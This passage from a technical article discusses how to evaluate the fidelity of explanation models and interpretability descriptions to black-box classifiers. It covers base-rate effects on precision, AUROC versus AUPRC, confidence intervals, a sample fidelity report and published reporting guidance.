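The correction removes the bias from the class mix, but not the uncertainty from a small sample. A description with perfect recall has an estimated precision of 100% if it makes no mistakes on 64 inactive inputs, but only 6% if it makes one. The next table gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate when a description makes no mistakes on the inactive inputs. The last column gives the corresponding precision for a recall of 90% and an activation rate of 1 in 1,000.

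| Inactive inputs tested | Highest plausible false positive rate | Lowest plausible precision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.3% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 47% |

Averaging over many features helps only partly. Four inactive passages for each of 1,000 features give 4,000 passages, enough to estimate the average false positive rate well. But average precision also depends on how the false positives are distributed across features. If every description has a false positive rate of 10%, average precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 is 0.9%. If half the descriptions have a rate of 0% and the other half 20%, average precision is about 50%, even though the average false positive rate is the same.

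The correction also assumes that the test inputs are typical of their class. Kurochkin and colleagues' active examples exclude the weaker half of activations, so the recall they measure may be too high for the feature as a whole, and correcting the base rate does not fix that.

Some studies exclude rarely active features before scoring explanations. Tian and colleagues require each feature to have at least 15 activating texts in 2 million tokens, and at least 90% of those texts must still activate the feature after being shortened. Of 10,000 features sampled from their largest SAE, 2,061 remained. *From Activation to Intervention* also removes features that are almost never active. Published averages therefore tend to leave out the rarest features, for which class imbalance is greatest.

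### Harder negatives and generated text

Random inactive inputs are often too easy to classify. For the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", most random sentences do not contain "stop", so a description that mentions only "stop" is enough to classify them correctly. If the inactive inputs were sentences such as "the bus stop is closed", the same description would give the wrong prediction for all of them, and its balanced accuracy would fall from nearly 100% to 50%.

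Kurochkin and colleagues suggest this as future work, by looking for inactive contexts where one would expect the feature to be active, for example because they contain its most common tokens. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses harder negatives in a test with human readers, who see a description and two texts with similar meanings, only one of which activates the feature. Guessing would score about 25 out of 50. Readers averaged 31.67 with descriptions from an earlier method, Activation Oracles, and did better with those from SAEExplainer.

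Harder negatives reveal broad descriptions with far fewer test inputs, but the resulting false positive rate no longer applies to natural text. To recover the natural rate, an evaluator has to know how common the hard cases are:

$$f = w\,f_{\text{hard}} + (1-w)\,f_{\text{easy}}$$

Here $f$ is the false positive rate on natural text and $w$ is the share of inactive inputs that are hard negatives. Suppose the "stop" feature is active in 1 sentence in 1,000, and equally many sentences contain "stop" in contexts where the feature is inactive. Then $w$ is about 0.001, $f_{\text{hard}}$ is 1 and $f_{\text{easy}}$ is 0. The false positive rate is 0.1% and precision is 50%, as in the earlier case of an explanation that is twice too broad. Using the hard negatives' rate of 100% as $f$ would give a precision of 0.1%.

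Another approach is to generate inputs that should activate the unit and count how many do. This estimates precision directly, without searching through thousands of inactive inputs. Huang and colleagues measured precision this way. Tian and colleagues do this without a description. They show a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, ask for 10 new texts with the same properties, and call the share of new texts that activate it the feature's "sensitivity". This corresponds to the precision of an ideal description, because the feature's activations are the reference, although elsewhere "sensitivity" means recall.

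Of 1,347 features that seemed well explained, with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they were inactive on at least half of the new texts. Of these, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. To check whether the generated texts were the problem, Tian and colleagues asked human raters to compare 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with its activating examples. The raters found 79% of them indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate the feature. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs became larger, a trend that the usual interpretability scores do not show.

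Generated inputs may be clearer or less varied than natural text, and ten texts per feature give only a coarse estimate. Evaluators also introduce errors when they combine generated positives with ordinary data and assume that none of the ordinary data fits the description, since some of it will. Oikarinen and colleagues liken this to the missing-labels test. Evaluators who work this way tend to use inverse AUROC or the mean activation difference. Missing labels hardly affect these metrics, but for the same reason the metrics cannot detect a description that is too narrow.

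### Two findings about AUPRC

AUPRC passed both tests and AUROC failed one. McDermott and colleagues argue that AUPRC is not generally better for imbalanced data, but they address a different question from Oikarinen and colleagues. They examine which ranking mistakes each metric weights most, and which groups benefit when someone selects a model by that metric. Oikarinen and colleagues examine whether a score clearly falls when a description fits twice as many inputs as it should.

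The second result follows from McDermott and colleagues' own formula. AUPRC divides the false positive rate at each threshold by the share of inputs above that threshold. If a unit is active on 1 input in 1,000, and its description fits all of those inputs plus an equal number of inactive ones, the false positive rate is about 0.001 and the share of inputs that fit is 0.002. The ratio is one half, so AUPRC falls by 0.5. AUROC uses the false positive rate undivided and counts ties as half, so it falls by only 0.0005.

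The extra-labels test therefore creates the mistakes that AUPRC penalises most, which are false positives tied with true positives at the top of the ranking. This weighting suits descriptions of rare units, because a reader searching for inputs that fit the description will see those false positives first. McDermott and colleagues also consider AUPRC suitable for searches for a few positives. Their main objection, that AUPRC can favour groups of people with more positives, matters little when scoring the description of a single unit.

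However, AUPRC depends on the base rate, so a similar problem can return when an evaluator averages over units. Selecting an SAE by its average AUPRC on natural text could therefore favour one whose features are active more often, even if its descriptions are no better. Oikarinen and colleagues explain AUROC's failure by the conventional view that it is a poor choice for imbalanced data. Their results support that view for detecting overly broad descriptions, but they did not test it on other tasks.

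## What evaluators should report

An explanation model can be good enough for one use and useless for another, so evaluators should settle what people will use it for before they choose a metric. Five common uses call for different figures:

| Use of the explanation model | What to report |
|---|---|
| Predicting the black box's decisions | Agreement rate for each class |
| Reproducing the order in which the black box ranks cases | AUROC or a rank correlation |
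| Reproducing the black box's probabilities | Squared error and skill |
| Finding the rare cases that the black box flags | Precision and recall at the natural base rate |
| Checking whether the black box treats groups equally | Mean error in each group |

### Why the uses need different metrics

Someone who wants to predict decisions needs to know how often the two models agree on each class, because overall accuracy mostly reflects the more common class. A reader who has these two rates and the base rate can also calculate accuracy, precision, F1, kappa and the Matthews correlation.

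Other users, such as a clinic that works through its waiting list from highest to lowest risk, need only the order of cases. AUROC suits them if the reference is the black box's class. If the evaluator also has the black box's scores, a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau uses more information because it checks the order of every pair of inputs. But when the black box flags 40 of 1,000 cases, 92% of all pairs consist of two unflagged cases and only 0.2% consist of two flagged ones. A high tau may therefore mostly reflect agreement on the order of unflagged cases. Calculating tau separately for the flagged cases would show whether the explanation model and the black box also agree on their order.

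When an explanation model outputs probabilities, evaluators should compare them with the black box's probabilities, not its classes. If the black box outputs 0.6, a perfect copy also outputs 0.6, but its squared error against the class (1) is 0.16. An explanation model that outputs 1 would have no error, so testing against classes favours models whose probabilities are more extreme than the black box's. The skill score then measures the fraction of a constant prediction's error that the explanation model removes.

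Evaluators have to measure precision at the natural base rate, because a reader searching for the cases that the black box flags cares about wasted effort. In the 1,000-case example, the broad model finds 30 of the 40 flagged cases and wrongly flags 48 others, so this reader would examine 78 cases to find 30. On a balanced test set, the same model's precision would be 94%, and the reader would expect almost no wasted effort.

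Precision and recall do not settle whether the broad model is better than the narrow one, which finds 12 flagged cases and makes no wrong flags. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit for medical prediction models, and it can answer this question:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{correct flags} - w \times \text{wrong flags}}{\text{number of cases}}$$

Here $w$ is the harm of a wrong flag divided by the benefit of a correct one. In a fidelity test, a flag is correct if the black box flags the same case. Per 1,000 cases, the broad model's net benefit is $30 - 48w$ and the narrow model's is 12, so the broad model is better if $w$ is below 0.375 and worse than flagging nothing if $w$ is above 0.625. Ranking models by accuracy is equivalent to setting $w$ to 1, and ranking them by balanced accuracy is equivalent to setting it to 1/24, so an evaluator who picks either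 score also picks a value of $w$, perhaps without meaning to.

Evaluators checking how a black box treats different groups should report mean error, because it measures how far the explanation model distorts the demographic parity gap. They should also report the agreement rate for each group, because errors can cancel out in the mean.

### A minimum report

Whatever the main metric, readers need seven things to interpret it:

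- the black box's base rate on the test inputs
- the full confusion matrix
- the score of a constant explanation model on the same inputs
- the threshold for each model and how the evaluator chose it
- the evaluation distribution, and any rebalancing of training or test data
- the number of cases in the rarer class, overall and in each group
- confidence intervals

Evaluators should report thresholds because they can change the result completely. An explanation model that returns half of the black box's probability for every patient has a recall of 0% at a threshold of 0.5, but 100% at a threshold of 0.25. For the black box, evaluators should use the threshold that its users apply. Van Calster and colleagues argue that this threshold should depend on the consequences of a decision, not on which value gives the best score. In their ovarian-tumour example, doctors often use a threshold of 10%,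 which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. If the explanation model needs a different threshold, evaluators should choose it on separate data, because choosing the best one on the test set will make fidelity look too high.

When evaluators generate the test inputs, they should explain how and report fidelity both close to the explained input and over the whole neighbourhood, since Burger found a large difference between the two. Burger also reports fidelity separately from the share of generated inputs that could not exist and the stability of the explanation under new samples, instead of merging all three into one reliability score.

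Rebalancing has a different effect depending on whether it is applied to the black box's training data, the explanation model's training data or the test set. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on SMOTE, which balances classes by creating synthetic examples of the rarer one. It concludes that classifiers trained on balanced data overestimate the rarer class's probability. In one study it covers, with 1,566 prediction models on four health databases, random resampling led to overestimated risks and generally did not improve AUROC.

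Rebalancing training data from a base rate of 4% to 50% multiplies the odds of the rarer class by 24, so a model that learns the new base rate perfectly gives a probability of 50% to a case whose correct probability is 4%. If an evaluator rebalances the explanation model's training data but not the black box's, the explanation model can have a high AUROC even when its probabilities are far off, and a report that gives only AUROC would not show the error.

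For confidence intervals around a proportion, such as recall or precision, the Wilson interval works well even with small counts. If the observed proportion is $\hat{p}$ in $n$ cases, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Evaluators can use the bootstrap to compute a 95% confidence interval for AUROC or squared error. They draw test inputs at random with replacement, recalculate the score, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores form the interval.

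Both methods treat the test cases as independent, which is wrong if an evaluator tests many altered copies of each patient. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, show how to correct for this. They planted a flaw in each of 24 models that predict outcomes after a stroke, and had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, audit every model three times. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. To allow for repeated runs on the same model, Liu and Yang used an effective sample size of

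$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per model and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The three runs always agreed, so $\rho$ was 1 and the 72 runs counted as only 24. The resulting interval was 80% to 99%. Treating the runs as independent would have given 88% to 99%.

### A sample report

Here is a minimum report for the broad model. The description of the patients and their division into two groups are invented.

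| Item | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Use | Predicting which patients the black box flags |
| Evaluation distribution | 1,000 randomly chosen patients whose records neither model learned from |
| Rebalancing | None |
| Thresholds | Black box: 0.5, as in clinical use. Explanation model: none, because it outputs only yes or no |
| Black box's base rate | 40 of 1,000, or 4.0% |
| Flagged by both models | 30 |
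| Flagged by the black box only | 10 |
| Flagged by the explanation model only | 48 |
| Flagged by neither | 912 |
| Recall | 30 of 40, or 75% (60% to 86%) |
| Agreement on unflagged patients | 912 of 960, or 95.0% (93.4% to 96.2%) |
| Precision | 30 of 78, or 38.5% (28.4% to 49.6%) |
| Accuracy | 94.2% (92.6% to 95.5%) |
| Constant model that flags nobody | Accuracy 96.0%, recall 0%, precision undefined |

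| By group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 700 | 300 |
| Flagged by the black box | 34 | 6 |
| Recall | 26 of 34, or 76% (60% to 88%) | 4 of 6, or 67% (30% to 90%) |
| False positive rate | 33 of 666, or 5.0% (3.5% to 6.9%) | 15 of 294, or 5.1% (3.1% to 8.2%) |
| Mean error | +3.6 percentage points | +4.3 percentage points |

Although the test set has 1,000 patients, the interval for recall is 26 points wide because only the 40 flagged patients count towards recall. Accuracy has a much narrower interval, but it measures something less useful.

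The explanation model's accuracy is 1.8 points below the constant model's. Both models were tested on the same patients and differ only on the 78 whom the explanation model flags, so comparing their separate intervals would be a mistake. A paired comparison on those 78 patients puts the gap between 0.1 and 3.5 points. The interval for precision leads to the same conclusion, because it lies below the 50% needed to beat the constant model. The explanation model is still far more useful for finding flagged patients, because the constant model flags none.

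### When one group has too few cases

We cannot tell from the sample report whether the explanation model performs worse on group B. Recall is 10 points lower for that group, but a 95% interval for the difference runs from 48 points lower to 19 points higher. If the black box had flagged nobody in group B, recall and AUROC would be undefined for that group.

The best remedy is more data, which is easier to get for fidelity than for accuracy. Fidelity compares the explanation model with the black box's predictions, so evaluators need only patients' inputs, not the known outcomes that measuring accuracy requires. A hospital can therefore use records of patients who are still under treatment. At group B's base rate of 2%, finding 100 flagged patients would take about 5,000 records.

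Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller class for testing a medical prediction model. If recall is 75%, its confidence interval is 66% to 82% with 100 flagged cases and 69% to 80% with 200. Detecting a gap of a few percentage points between groups would take far more cases.

To save effort, an evaluator can run the explanation model on every flagged patient in the group and only a random sample of the rest. This leaves recall and the false positive rate unbiased, and the evaluator can then calculate precision from those two rates and the group's natural base rate. Repeating the test on the same patients, or copying the records of flagged ones, adds no information about the group.

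If no more records exist, the report should give the counts and the interval without ranking the groups. Leaving the group out, or merging it with a larger one, would hide that nobody knows how well the explanation model works for that group. Mean error is easier to estimate than recall because it uses all 300 patients in group B. In the sample report, the difference in mean error between the groups has a margin of about ±3.2 points, compared with more than ±30 for recall. Even the 3.2-point margin is too wide here, because the black box's own demographic parity gap is only 2.9 points.

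### What carries over from published guidance

Most recent guidance on classifier metrics is about medical models that predict real outcomes. Much of it also applies to fidelity if evaluators treat the black box's output as the outcome to be predicted.

The most detailed checklist comes from Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, which sets out 27 items that any study of a clinical prediction model should report. They drew up the list through two rounds of surveys, the second with 200 respondents, and a meeting of 28 experts and patient representatives. Eight of its requirements have a close equivalent for fidelity:

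| TRIPOD+AI asks for | Equivalent for fidelity |
|---|---|
| Sources of data and how representative they are | The evaluation distribution |
| Differences between development and evaluation data | Differences between the inputs used to fit the explanation model and those used to test it |
| A justification of the sample size | Enough black-box positives, overall and by group |
| All performance measures, with reasons | All fidelity metrics, with the use that each one serves |
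| Any methods for class imbalance and any later recalibration | Any rebalancing of either model's training data or of the test set |
| The type of output and how the developers chose thresholds | The outputs compared and both models' thresholds |
| Numbers of participants and outcome events | Numbers of test inputs and black-box positives |
| Results with confidence intervals, including key subgroups | The same |

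Some of the checklist's items become irrelevant, such as the qualifications of the people who judged the outcomes, because the black box's output needs no human judgement. The checklist has no item for a constant model's score or the full confusion matrix, so researchers could follow it and still not show that an accuracy of 94.2% is worse than a constant model's. It also covers only what researchers disclose, not whether their methods are sound. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a companion tool for that purpose, which assesses quality, risk of bias and applicability.

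*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster et al., *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) assesses 32 measures. It recommends reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome class.

All four are useful for testing fidelity, and the calibration plot becomes simpler. Real outcomes are only 0 or 1, so researchers have to group or smooth the data to compare predicted risks with observed frequencies. A black box outputs a probability for every input, so an evaluator can plot that probability directly against the explanation model's. If an explanation model halved every probability, the plot would be a straight line with the wrong slope, which is easy to notice.

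Van Calster and colleagues' main argument against accuracy, F1 and similar scores does not directly apply to fidelity. They call a measure "proper" if, on average, no model can beat one that gives the correct probabilities. At a threshold of 10%, a correct model flags patients with a 15% risk, most of whom turn out to be healthy. A model that understated those risks would flag fewer of them and be more accurate, so accuracy is improper at that threshold. Fidelity, however, is measured against the black box's output. If the black box flags these patients, an explanation model that understates their risk loses accuracy, and an exact copy of the black box gets a perfect score on every one of these metrics. The reason for caution with F1 and accuracy as fidelity measures is how they rank imperfect copies when classes are imbalanced.

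Two further recommendations from Van Calster and colleagues apply here unchanged. They advise against comparing models using results from different data sets, and they encourage researchers to publish a protocol in advance so that nobody can pick the most favorable metric afterwards.

### High fidelity without the network's advantage

Even a complete report on output agreement does not show whether the explanation model captures what makes the black box accurate. Eshbaugh tested this for neural networks that predict quantities. For each data set, Eshbaugh fitted a linear baseline to the true outcomes, trained a neural network on the same outcomes, and fitted a linear explanation model to the network's predictions. Eshbaugh measured fidelity as the R² between the explanation model and the network, and called it the linearity score.

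| Data | Fidelity to the network | Baseline's R² on true outcomes | Network's R² on true outcomes | Explanation model's R² on true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic curve | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The synthetic curve, $y = x\sin x$ plus noise, was a check that the score is near zero when no straight line can fit the network's predictions. On the insurance data, the explanation model accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions, yet it predicted real costs worse than the baseline did.

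Part of this result is unavoidable. The baseline is the linear model that best fits the outcomes, so no other linear model should beat it, even one that is highly faithful to the network. The network's advantage over the baseline comes from the nonlinear part of its predictions, which a linear explanation model leaves out.

The drop from 0.78 to 0.67 is harder to explain. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits on the same large data set, the drop would mean about 85% of the network's squared error was a linear function of the inputs. A linear correction would then raise the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98, which seems implausible. A small test set or differences in fitting may have widened the gap.

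Eshbaugh's experiment on Californian house prices shows that fidelity can stay the same while the explanation model goes from less accurate than the network to more accurate. Eshbaugh trained both models on the middle 80% of homes by income. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and among the 10% with the highest incomes. In the middle range, the explanation model's error (RMSE) was 0.199 higher than the network's, but among the highest incomes it was 0.086 lower, because the network did badly there. Among the lowest incomes, fidelity fell to 0.289.

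An evaluator who has true labels can guard against this by reporting the accuracy of the black box, the explanation model and a simple model trained directly on the labels. An evaluator without labels can still report how much of the black box's behaviour the explanation model misses. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) does this for a language model that grades essays. Its explanation models had an R² of 0.81 to 0.95, and the paper warns that the feature importances derived from them do not describe the 5% to 19% of the variation in grades that the models missed.

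### The same answers for different reasons

Two models can also agree because they rely on different features that usually occur together. If every patient on a ventilator is sedated and no other patients are, a black box that uses ventilation and an explanation model that uses sedation will agree on every real patient. Only a patient with one and not the other would reveal the difference, so tests on ordinary data cannot detect it, whichever metric the evaluator uses.

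In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how often such differences arise between language models. They asked whether researchers can learn about a closed language model by studying an open one, whose internals are public, so their stand-ins were language models rather than simple models. They compared 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on the 3,270 validation questions of BoolQ, which are yes-or-no questions about short passages.

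Prediction fidelity was the squared correlation ($r^2$) between two models' log-odds of "true" over "false" across questions. Attribution fidelity was the squared correlation between the changes in the two models' log-odds when sentences were deleted from the prompt one at a time. Each change shows how much a model relied on the deleted sentence.

Across all pairs of models, median fidelity was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.168. Random noise does not explain the gap, since repeated measurements of the attributions had correlations of at least 0.913. Prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons across seven test settings.

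Much of the gap between prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity came from mixing the two classes. A correlation over all questions is high partly because both models give high scores to one class and low scores to the other. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions whose correct answer was "true", median fidelity was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. For "false", the medians were 0.407 and 0.429. Among questions that both models answered correctly, attribution fidelity was higher than prediction fidelity.

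Prediction fidelity measured by correlation is sensitive to the base rate. Suppose that within each class, two models' log-odds have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and that each model's class means are 3 units apart. With equal classes, $r^2$ over all inputs is 0.77. With 4% positives it is 0.49, and within either class it is 0.36. Evaluators who report a correlation should therefore also report it for each class.

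Agreement between models' internal signals could not replace testing attributions. The open models' attention patterns, which show how strongly a model links each word to others, had a median $r^2$ of 0.904 with one another. But one model's attention was almost unrelated to the sentences that mattered to another model, with a median $r^2$ of 0.002.

Averages also hide cases where a stand-in works well. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to identify the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o. Qwen was right 82% of the time on the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported its own answer, and 47% of the time on the rest. A simple method based on shared words was right 63% of the time on that same third. They recommend measuring both kinds of fidelity before using one model to explain another, and changing the input in ways that match the claim.

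Simple explanation models can fail in the same way. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, cites experiments by Riccardo Guidotti in which rule-based methods failed to recover all the features in the correct rules as the number of features grew. Stefanowski concludes that high fidelity alone can mislead and that evaluators need several metrics.

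### Metrics for attributions disagree too

Evaluators who compare feature attributions instead of outputs must also choose a metric. In *How Class Imbalance Treatments Distort SHAP Attribution Fidelity*, Kara used simulations to rank six strategies for handling imbalance by how much they distort SHAP values. Kara scored the strategies with 11 metrics and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

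Eight metrics depend only on the order of features or on which features are at the top. Their rankings of the strategies agreed fairly well, with a tau of at least 0.47 for every pair of metrics. The other two, the L1 and L2 distances, measure how far the SHAP values are from the reference. They agreed perfectly with each other, but their tau with the other eight was between −0.20 and 0.33. Six strategies form 15 pairs, so a tau of 0.20 means that two metrics ordered nine pairs the same way and six the opposite way, which is close to chance.

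The remaining metric, cosine similarity, uses the SHAP values but ignores their overall scale, and its results agreed with those of the order-based metrics. The metrics therefore probably differ mainly in whether they respond to scale. If a strategy doubled every SHAP value, the L1 and L2 distances would grow while the other nine metrics stayed the same.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) compared models trained with and without SMOTE on one credit data set. SMOTE distorted the predicted probabilities, but the models' importance rankings of 48 features still had a correlation of 0.96. An evaluator could therefore use a model trained with SMOTE to learn which features matter most, but not to tell an applicant how many percentage points a feature added to the predicted risk.

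The ranking is less reliable when features are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 30 models on synthetic data with two groups of five correlated features, and checked whether the models agreed on which feature mattered more in each pair from the same group. With balanced classes, 7 of the 20 pairs were unstable. With one positive for every five negatives, all 20 were. The highest rate of disagreement rose only from 48% to 52%, so imbalance mainly made more pairs unstable.

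*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) concludes that when criteria rank explanations differently, which explanation looks more faithful depends partly on the criterion chosen. Reports on attributions should therefore name the criterion and include at least one metric for the attributions' order and one for their size.

### Checking individual claims

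A high average fidelity is also weak evidence that any single statement a reader takes from an explanation model is correct. In Liu and Yang's audit, GPT-6 Astra wrote an explanation model for each black box, and these models reproduced the black boxes' log-odds with a mean R² of 0.976. GPT-6 Astra also listed problems in each black box, such as a sudden jump in risk at a certain age. Of the 1,089 listed problems that a program could check, 60% failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance.

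In 63% of the failures, the black box did, on average, behave as reported, but the effect was smaller than the test's minimum of 0.25 in log-odds. The program found no sign of the reported behaviour in 164 cases, or 15% of all checkable reports.

The opposite error, missing a real problem, can also leave R² high. One type of planted flaw lowered the log-odds by 1 for a group that made up 6% to 13% of patients. If the group is 10% of patients and the variance of the log-odds is 2, an explanation model that misses the flaw entirely but is otherwise perfect still has an R² of about 0.95, even though it overstates the odds of death for those patients by a factor of 2.7.

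Querying the black box can expose both kinds of error without any outcome data. To check a reported jump in risk at age 75, an evaluator can take real patients' records, set the ages just below and just above 75, and compare the black box's predictions.
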